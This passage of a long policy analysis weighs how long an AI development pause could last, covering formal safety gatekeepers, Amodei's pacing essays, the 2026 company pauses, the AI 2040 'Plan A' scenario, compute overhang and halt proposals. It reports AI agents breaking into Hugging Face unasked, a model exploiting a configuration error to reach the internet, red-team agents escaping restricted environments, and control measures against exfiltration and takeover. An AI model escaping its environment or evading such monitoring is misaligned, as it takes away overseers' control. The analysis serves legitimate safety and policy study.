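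The missing Super Mario experiment was to use infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory for reasoning about the worst case over many possible probabilities. A commenter who had studied the theory for half a year could not work out what the experiment would be, and said that the teacher, Vanessa, could not guess either. Kolly and Segerie quote her as saying that only three people in the world fully understand the theory. ARIA later partly answered the complaint about missing prototypes by inviting proposals for self-contained ones in simple settings such as Atari games. A success there would show that the parts fit together, but it would be little evidence about models of the real world, because a game has exact rules that its programmers wrote.

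The sceptics' clearest estimate of the duration comes from a single commenter, whose "intuition" was that the simulation would take far longer than the plan's timeline, closer to 60 years than to 6. The comment does not break down the work, so 60 years is a guess. Six years is roughly the time from the plan's publication to 2029, when construction would start under the roadmap. Another participant replied that the world model would be a very coarse projection of the world, not a simulation of it. If so, the guess is about a larger project than the one Dalrymple had in mind. In a discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter said that people need not build the model by hand.

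Any estimate therefore depends on how much of the modelling AI can do. Dickson expects this help to come too late. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and that an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more of the same. He thinks decisive help will come from superintelligence, if it comes at all. His argument is weaker if many fast copies can work at once, though they cannot supply missing measurements. Kolly and Segerie judged that an AI would be able to do publishable AI research, and so improve itself, before it could write the world model. The project would then have to begin when rivals had the most to gain by racing ahead.

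### A claim that verifiable general AI is impossible

If general AI could never be verified as safe, no pause would be long enough. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that "verifiably safe AGI" runs into the limits of computation. His first theorem is that no general procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Such a procedure would have to make no mistakes, recognise every safe system and finish in a reasonable time.

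He treats an AI as a program and safety as a set P of acceptable behaviours. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to P, provided that some programs' behaviour does and others' does not. The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program A and input w, one can write a new program that first runs A on w and, if that run ends, behaves in a way known to be safe. If a program that never responds counts as unsafe, the new program is safe exactly when A halts on w, so a perfect checker could tell whether A halts.

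Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker could in principle search every state of one fixed machine. But the search may take impossibly long, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds for all finite configurations.

The second main result concerns AI that rewrites itself. Let φₓ be the behaviour of program x, and Φ(x) the program that x turns itself into. The question is whether x belongs to the set

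{x : φₓ ∈ P if and only if φ_Φ(x) ∈ P},

which contains the programs whose safety status survives the change. The theorem assumes that the new behaviour depends only on the old behaviour, that a program which never responds is unsafe and remains so, and that the change makes at least one safe program unsafe. No algorithm can then decide membership for every x.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That does not follow, because a question can have no general algorithm and still have provable answers in particular cases. Suppose "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every whole number, and each upgraded program starts by running the old one on 0. If the result is 0, the new program hangs on every input; otherwise it returns the old program's answer plus one. This rule meets all the conditions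 of the theorem, and it gives the safe program that returns its input unchanged an unsafe successor. But if the first program adds 1 to its input, its successor adds 2, the next adds 3, and so on. None of these programs returns 0 when given 0, so every version is provably safe, although no two versions behave alike.

A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that comes without a proof, so it does not need to decide the safety of every program. This gives up completeness, the second of the three demands. Gumbau Mezquita himself writes that if an AI must attach a proof to each action, checking stays fast, but the AI loses safe actions whose proofs are too long. He adds that the second theorem may not apply if developers allow only certain kinds of self-modification. He describes both restrictions as sacrifices of capability or speed, and advocates of gatekeepers openly accept such sacrifices.

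He also proves that any checker that looks only at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs can miss a violation outside that set. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a proof about the program itself. The short proof about the tank covered every later minute, though nobody had observed any of them. The preprint therefore gives no reason to think that systems restricted to verified actions are impossible. How much useful work such systems can do still depends on the models.

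### How complete a model has to be

A proof about a firewall needs a model of data packets, the firewall's rules and the processor that runs it. People designed all three and can describe them exactly. The proof can cover every possible sequence of packets, so it doesn't need a model of the attackers' minds. Omohundro argues more generally that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the digital channels in the design. The firewall model leaves out stolen passwords and faulty chips, which need other defences. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both favour verified software of this sort, so there is little dispute here about whether the model is complete. Hatfield-Dodds adds, however, that better software security is no substitute for work on AI safety.

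A power grid model has to account for people, but mostly in large numbers. Suppose a million households each draw 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and their choices are independent. Total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt, so the model can ignore individual households. But independence is an assumption about people. If a cheap tariff leads 100,000 drivers to start charging their cars at 7 kilowatts at the same moment, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. A sound model has to allow for that jump, and the operator has to hold more power in reserve or stagger the charging.

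Ammann describes a design that makes the task easier. The AI controls the system only while a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety, so the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead at any time. This is close to the guarantees about approximations over short periods that Dickson allows. The remaining dispute is whether the bounds would be tight enough to be useful. A trial could test this by measuring how many of the AI's useful actions the gatekeeper blocks and how much the extra reserves cost.

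A safety guarantee for a persuasive chatbot would have to bound the chatbot's effect on the listener's mind. Dickson notes that developers cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private message or a political speech, and that a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. One commenter, who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis, asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound approximation of human psychology. A model that treats every action as possible after a person reads a message is sound, but a gatekeeper using it would have to block every message. Modeling average behavior doesn't solve the problem, because the harm may come from what one person does.

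Ammann considers natural language too open for a formal specification of safety and does not recommend the approach for chatbots. For AI that might manipulate people, she suggests requiring a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This could work for a calculation or a fully specified design, but a request for advice has many acceptable answers. The same commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would survive such a restriction, which affects any estimate of how long a general gatekeeper would take to build. A gatekeeper that must approve free conversation needs a model of people that neither side knows how to build. Forbidding free conversation would allow a much smaller model, but the AI would then be restricted to a narrower range of tasks.

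## The view that a pause can last months to about two years

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major AI company stopped. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and did not explain where a pause was needed.

A common objection is that a six-month pause would change little. Training is only one stage in building a model. A company that already planned to spend those six months on design and data would have lost no time, and one that had to postpone a training run could have improved its methods while it waited. The letter also did not ask for a pause in chip research, so hardware would have kept improving.

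Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that nobody could have made good use of a slowdown in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says that slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

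### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Amodei wrote the essay in September 2026 to argue for a slowdown, because two developments had changed his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that people would lose the ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

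He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
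- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman said OpenAI would match the first commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The second step raises a problem under competition law, because rivals who agree to develop their products more slowly may look like a cartel. Amodei wants the American government to grant a waiver, but Constantin notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

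Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use it to advance alignment. He hopes to delay dangerous models by that long, not to stop training for that long, because pacing, as he defines it, lets training continue. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer. Developers can do all of this without a world model or a verifier. His estimate is therefore for a different kind of safety work from the one ARIA funds, and it is not evidence that two years would be enough for formal guarantees.

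In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. The September essay left some room for such a pause. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, the essay describes four levels of coordination with China, the highest being a full pause.

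### The pauses that companies made in 2026

While this debate went on, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own training.

| Company | Start | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Announced on 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
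| Anthropic | November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI used the first of these pauses to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic described its own summer pause in a post about its alignment and security work.

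The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws that OpenAI had not known about. The company then fixed the flaws the agents had found and tightened its network restrictions.

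OpenAI judged for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

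In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed pre-training from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

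These episodes show that a leading company can interrupt important training for days or weeks and find useful work in the meantime. They are poor evidence of how long a coordinated pause could last, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its rivals were free to continue. A company that stops alone loses ground every day, so it has a strong reason to restart quickly. Under an agreement it would lose less, but it would need to know that the others had stopped, and none of the 2026 pauses tested whether a company could know this.

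### How much delay a pause gains

A six-week pause may delay dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's postponement. His median estimate is a delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues while the training run is on hold. By January the researchers may have better methods, which would let the run make up much of the lost time.

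Lifland also modelled a rule that Amodei wants in law. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. If the rule had applied from January 2027 to every small improvement, it would have delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

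Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. But even the largest is less than half of the one year Amodei hopes to gain, so Amodei's goal would require longer waiting periods or additional limits. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it restricts the work that continues while a training run is postponed.

### Commercial pressure and a lead that runs out

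The obvious reason to expect a short pause is competition between companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, as biologists did when they met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for work with DNA, but that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The sums in AI are larger. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest stock-market debut on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Investors' money did not prevent Anthropic from announcing the six-week delay eleven days later, but it might prevent a company from giving up a whole generation of models.

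A pause can also benefit the leading company commercially. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says it would be convenient for Anthropic if competitors stopped while its own revenue continued. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly objects to letting the industry police itself, because Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Such suspicion makes an agreement harder to reach and to keep. Amodei's answer is to let outsiders check the companies and to put the rules into law. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

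That fear rests on a limit that applies even if every American company cooperates. Suppose that they are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals and that both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese draw level after nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the Chinese need 18 months to catch up. But the Americans make nine months' progress in that time, so their models still arrive only nine months late. In general, if the lead is L months and the leader advances at a fraction r of normal speed, the lead lasts

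T = L / (1 − r),

and the delay is (1 − r)T, which equals L whatever the value of r. A gentler slowdown lasts longer without gaining any more time. Once the lead has gone, the leader cannot slow down again without falling behind.

The slowdown can last longer if the rival slows down too. Amodei wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. If the controls hold the Chinese to 80 per cent of normal speed while the Americans work at half speed, the nine-month lead in the example lasts 30 months and the delay grows to 15 months. Slowing down and trying to widen the lead are therefore compatible in this example, though The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to do both at once.

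It is unclear whether controls would make China more willing to pause. The same article describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In one case, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the player behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its chips are cut off.

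How long the American lead would last is uncertain. Thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei supposes, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier forward itself. A country that advances partly by copying will slow down when there is less to copy. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. How long such an agreement would hold is a separate question from how long one country can safely wait.

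### Belrose's objection about feedback

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that even a pause that held would do harm. She said that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers need to observe how an AI behaves and correct it repeatedly. A pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they turned to theory and toy experiments. In her view this work achieved very little, and some of it misled the field. She also thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, because methods such as training models on human feedback had improved both.

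Her other main worry was the overhang, the chips and unused software techniques that pile up during a pause and would speed development if it ended. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, which is 16-fold growth in a decade. After a pause that long, a sudden end could bring a jump in capabilities too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. The effect is much smaller for a short pause, since at the same rate computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.7 in two years and about 1.15 in six months. Companies would also go on buying chips, so the total stock could grow faster than this.

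Amodei accepts much of the argument about feedback as it applied in 2023, but he replies that the models have changed. The 2026 models can deceive, cheat and break into other computers, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. OpenAI's September pause gives this some support, since existing models found many of the weaknesses that the company then repaired. A slowdown also keeps some of the feedback that a complete stop would cut off, because developers still build stronger models but have longer to study each one before the next.

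These replies are strongest for failures that present models already show. If an agent escapes from its restricted environment, engineers can clearly see that it did, fix the hole and test it again within days. If some forms of deception appear only in much more capable systems, researchers can't observe them directly in today's models, however long they study them, and Belrose's objection still applies to those cases.

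Research on formal guarantees is partly the kind of theoretical work that she expected to go wrong in a pause. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof at once, whatever AI models are available, and much of the older theory had no comparable check. But errors in a world model can be found only through measurements and field trials. These can continue during a pause, though they may take longer than a year or two.

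## The view that a managed slowdown could last about ten years

Eli Lifland, who thinks the American lead is far too short, co-wrote a plan for a much longer slowdown with five other people. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, the United States and China slow AI development together from 2029 to 2040. The AI Futures Project subtitled its announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of". *AI 2040: Plan A* also tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

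The scenario is deliberately unrealistic in one respect. The American government makes only good decisions, while all other countries pursue their own interests and thwart the Americans when that benefits them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues that China might still agree to a deal because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The schedule therefore shows what an unusually wise American government might achieve, and a forecast of how long a real slowdown would last should be more cautious.

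### The schedule

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the scenario year by year.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and all new training runs stop |
| 2030 | Training and research resume under common rules |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances within the human range |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the parties stop raising its capabilities |
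| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, people hand more and more institutions over to AI, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins |

During the stop in 2029, companies can still run existing models. Each side inspects the other's data centres and installs devices there to check that nobody is training a new model. Most other countries join by the end of the year, forming a group called the Consortium. Training resumes in January 2030, but AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, says the parties could wait longer if they were not yet confident in their safeguards.

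From 2030 both countries raise a capability ceiling at the same time and rate. The eleven years therefore contain two stops, one of less than a year and another of about five, with a slowdown between them. Alexander writes that AIs at the level of human geniuses would spend about ten years on alignment after the second stop, but the scenario's dates leave only five.

Hamamoto lists four principles behind the rules: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes "total research transparency" as letting everyone see nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. If one party dislikes what another is doing, the parties discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

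The main drawback of openness is that a covert project could copy the published methods. One of the scenario's co-authors estimates that such a project could use about 38 per cent of all progress under total transparency, compared with 7 per cent if auditors worked in isolation and published almost nothing. But the co-author also estimates that total transparency would give the outside world 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions, while the secretive arrangement would give it practically none.

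Under the deal, most AI progress is meant to come from more computing power rather than better algorithms, because it is easier to reverse. A government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm that has leaked. More computing power also lets companies absorb the "safety tax", the extra cost of using a safer method. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Models that reasoned in "neuralese", strings of numbers with no readable meaning, might need less computing power but would be harder to monitor. The parties can ban neuralese and make up the difference with more chips.

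### Neither racing nor waiting

The authors expect a race to end badly for several reasons. Companies would probably lose control of their AIs if they let them improve themselves at nearly full speed, though one of the six authors puts the chance at only about 40 per cent. If companies kept control, a company head or a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. Other countries would also see what was coming and might go to war to prevent it.

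Astral Codex Ten lists four dangers of waiting that grow with time. The agreement may collapse, as arms-control treaties have, and a covert project using hidden chips may eventually overtake the legal ones. Better chips and algorithms will one day allow a small laboratory to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not then find every possible offender. Advanced AI might also help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Alexander thinks these dangers limit the delay to decades at most, and that the parties should aim to finish within one or two decades.

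In the scenario, the economy also grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and fees on computing and robots pay every American adult $45,000 that year and about $1 million by 2035. Gains this large would give voters good reason to keep the agreement. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that growth of 50 per cent in one year is realistic, and the authors say they are uncertain about the figures. If people gain less, the slowdown will be harder to sustain.

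### Why effort may matter more than years

The co-author who made the estimates about transparency argues that the length of a slowdown is only a rough guide to its value. A well-run slowdown of five years could reduce the risk much more than a badly run one of ten. How much a slowdown helps depends on how much safety work AI can do, whether researchers study systems like the ones that will eventually be dangerous, and how large a safety tax developers can bear. For example, if the world had slowed AI for years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would have had to discard much of what they learned during the slowdown.

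If one year of safety research at unaided human speed counts as one unit, a ten-year slowdown in which AI doubles the speed of research would yield 20 units. In a five-year slowdown, researchers might work at double speed for two years and then, with better AI, at 50 times human speed for three, for a total of 154 units. Even if only half of that work applied to later systems, the shorter slowdown would yield 77 useful units, almost four times as many as the longer one.

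The co-author guesses that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. To complete 1,000 years of that work in ten, research would have to average 100 times human speed, so the plan relies on AI to provide the speedup. This is also why the authors allow AI to reach the level of top experts before the long stop, even though more capable AI is more dangerous to work with.

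The same co-author gives these chances of a great future.

| Course | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run Plan A lasting ten years | 95 per cent |
| A uniform ten-year slowdown enforced by strict limits on computing, with no exemption for safety research | 50 per cent |
| No slowdown | 20 per cent |

On these figures, how the parties run a ten-year slowdown matters more (a difference of 45 percentage points) than whether they have a uniform slowdown or none (30 points). The figures are one person's judgements, not calculations. The co-author adds that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could do net harm, because it might use up political support and leave the world with more chips when the race resumes.

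Lifland is less hopeful. Hamamoto reports that Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72 per cent under Plan A, and the chance of a great future at 42 per cent. Under a race, he puts these chances at 25 and 10 per cent. His figures are medians over the ways governments might carry out each plan from early 2029, including poor ones, whereas the 95 per cent estimate assumes the plan goes well. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing.

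He also estimates that Plan A would give safety researchers the equivalent of 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, compared with 500,000 in a race, and a million researcher-years, compared with 200. The interval between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world would be about six years under the plan and one year in a race. Although this interval differs from the one between 2029 and 2040, it suggests that a typical attempt would gain about five years, half of what a reader might expect from "ten years". Nearly all of the extra safety effort would have to come from more computing and more researchers, because making the interval six times as long would not be enough to multiply researcher-years by 5,000.

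### Where formal guarantees enter

Until at least the mid-2030s, the plan's case for safety depends on control, meaning keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Guards search people entering and leaving the data centres. Connections to the outside are so slow that an AI would need decades to send out a copy of itself. AIs from other companies and countries watch its actions and report anything suspicious to people, while testers keep trying to defeat these measures. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the parties stop raising AI capability at the top human level.

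*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes alignment work proceeding in stages while these defences are in place. After setting up strong controls, researchers use better data, redesigned training and interpretability to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. They then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment research. The AIs develop systems that are more robustly understandable or provably safe only in the last stage.

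Alexander describes the best outcome as "some sort of more mathematical AI that it's possible to prove things about". The AIs would replace today's machine-learning systems with it and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible (it accepts correction). This is more ambitious than a gatekeeper, because the proof has to cover the AI itself. It also requires a mathematical definition of alignment that people accept.

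The project's alignment supplement, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* restates, covers the route to a handover in more detail, but for a different plan. In that plan, Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by only 1 to 12 months and spends most of that lead on safety. The supplement's authors call it a "very rough draft" and think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

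Under Plan C, the company keeps improving its AI until it could automate both AI development and the continuing safety work. The company then pauses and tries to make the AI trustworthy enough to manage what follows. The AI has to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make successors that are better in all three respects. By default, the company hands over to the AI when it is good enough at safety work and its "alignment looks robust enough". The company judges this from tests and study, which is a much lower standard than a proof.

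In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project confirmed that the supplement assumes much less time than Plan A, where many people would work with roughly human-level AIs for many years. A decade could therefore allow a stricter standard, but proofs are a hope in Plan A, not a condition for the handover. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, observes that Plan A's authors seem careful not to say that handing control to AI in 2040 would be wise.

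The supplement also considers whole brain emulation, which would run a person's mind on a computer so that people could keep up with AI without having to trust its judgement. One passage estimates, with "very low confidence", that a vast effort with powerful AIs could achieve this in three to five years. But an expert whom Dickson cites thought even a complete map of a human brain was unlikely in the next few decades. These estimates differ so much mainly because the shorter one assumes an enormous AI workforce. Hopes for provably safe AI depend on the same assumption.

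The plan's schedule therefore does not depend on building a general gatekeeper. Verified components would be useful much sooner, since inspectors need devices in data centres that neither side can corrupt, and control depends on software that expert-level AIs cannot break. Speed would also matter less after 2040. Alexander says that if trusted AIs asked to wait until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should agree.

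### The overhang dispute

The plan slows progress in algorithms but lets the number of chips grow enormously, so it creates a very large overhang. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. If the agreement collapsed, everyone could use the accumulated chips to build AI that improves itself, and this intelligence explosion would be much faster than one in 2030.

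Davidson calculates how much faster. Computing power grows about 100-fold in the scenario by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that every tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. If total computing power has grown by a factor C, the speed is multiplied by

5^(log₁₀ C).

The speedup is 5², or 25, times in 2033 and 5⁴, or about 600, times in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

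The second figure is much less secure than the first because it raises the same estimate to the fourth power. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing slows the explosion by a factor of six, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor lies between 3.5 and 8. If that factor applied equally to increases in computing, the range would be about 12 to 64 in 2033 and 150 to 4,100 in 2040.

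A comment under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the more basic problem that more chips cannot shorten a week-long experiment, and researchers may need its result before they can design the next one. Suppose a year-long intelligence explosion includes 50 days of such waiting. Making the other 315 days 600 times faster would reduce them to about half a day, but the whole explosion would still take more than 50 days, so it would be only about seven times faster than before. Governments would have weeks to react, still far less time than they would have had in 2030.

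Banned software adds to the overhang. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. Davidson also points out that as the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would have enough chips for a fast explosion. Each might then be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

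How much this matters depends on the danger without a slowdown. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making a later one 100 times faster could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast explosion, the plan might make a fast explosion possible.

The plan's main defence is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that neither could defend them against the other. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy its own chips before the other seized them, and both would return to agreed reserves of older computing power. The co-author quoted above accepts that without such preparations,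 the extra chips could easily make the outcome worse than if nobody had slowed down.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. If the explosion takes days, inspectors must notice cheating within hours, even though the cheat may have millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways to deceive them. The other country must then destroy the cheat's data centres before the cheat can defend them or copy its best models elsewhere.

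Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to attack. It would have to do so even though its own data centres would be destroyed in return, whereas under nuclear deterrence the threat of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. It would also have to accept the loss of chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. If the United States cheated, the destruction would even leave China weaker relative to the United States. In 2040 the United States would hold 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent, but after the destruction the reserves would restore the earlier division of 80 and 8 per cent. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems might make the decision automatically, which would remove human hesitation but require enormous trust in those systems.

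Davidson would prefer to begin the other way round, with a ban on new chips and chip factories while AI advances slowly through better software. This creates much less dry tinder. He acknowledges two serious drawbacks. AI developed this way may have to use neuralese sooner, and software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware. He is unsure which route is safer overall. His main reason for starting with software is that governments could later allow more chips if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories that were already earning money.

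The AI Futures Project lists this idea for further research. It cites Davidson's criticism and suggests working out a version of Plan A that limits mainly computing power, which it says would also be easier to enforce. A commenter on the project's announcement calls a similar version "Plan A*" and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Someone who replied ranks it among about five plans that can compete with the published one. Nobody in the exchange explains how the estimate was reached.

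In the same discussion, one commenter raises an objection that applies to both versions. The commenter fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. A limit on large data centres would then achieve little. Another participant answers that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, restricting chips also slows the search for better methods, and small groups can make little use of what others publish. The AI Futures Project lists this relationship between computing and algorithmic progress among the questions it wants researchers to study.

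### The authors' odds

Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance of governments adopting Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent and the chance of a race at 25 to 50 per cent, and that all five considered a race the most likely course. The chances of a good outcome under Plan A apply only if governments attempt it, so they are a poor guide to the overall chance of a good outcome.

The opportunity for a deal may also come too late. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, a year before that automation. Astral Codex Ten adds that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare, so engineers would have to start by early 2028 for a deal in early 2029.

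In August the team had already suggested starting with American regulation and extending it to other countries later. One option would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would not need a treaty, but it would not by itself produce the long stop at expert level that Plan A relies on.

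## The view that a halt should last decades or have no fixed end

Plan A has a timetable. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Advocates of a halt doubt that anyone can choose such a figure in advance, and would restart development only once a condition is met.

### Four proposals and how each would end

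The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They drafted their treaty because they think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment before building superintelligence.

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 (text in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts at least until scientists broadly agree it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey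 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon as another signatory. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

The other two proposals come from campaigners. PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. The non-profit ControlAI published a plan called *A Narrow Path*, which its founder explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

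| Proposal | Length or condition | Who decides |
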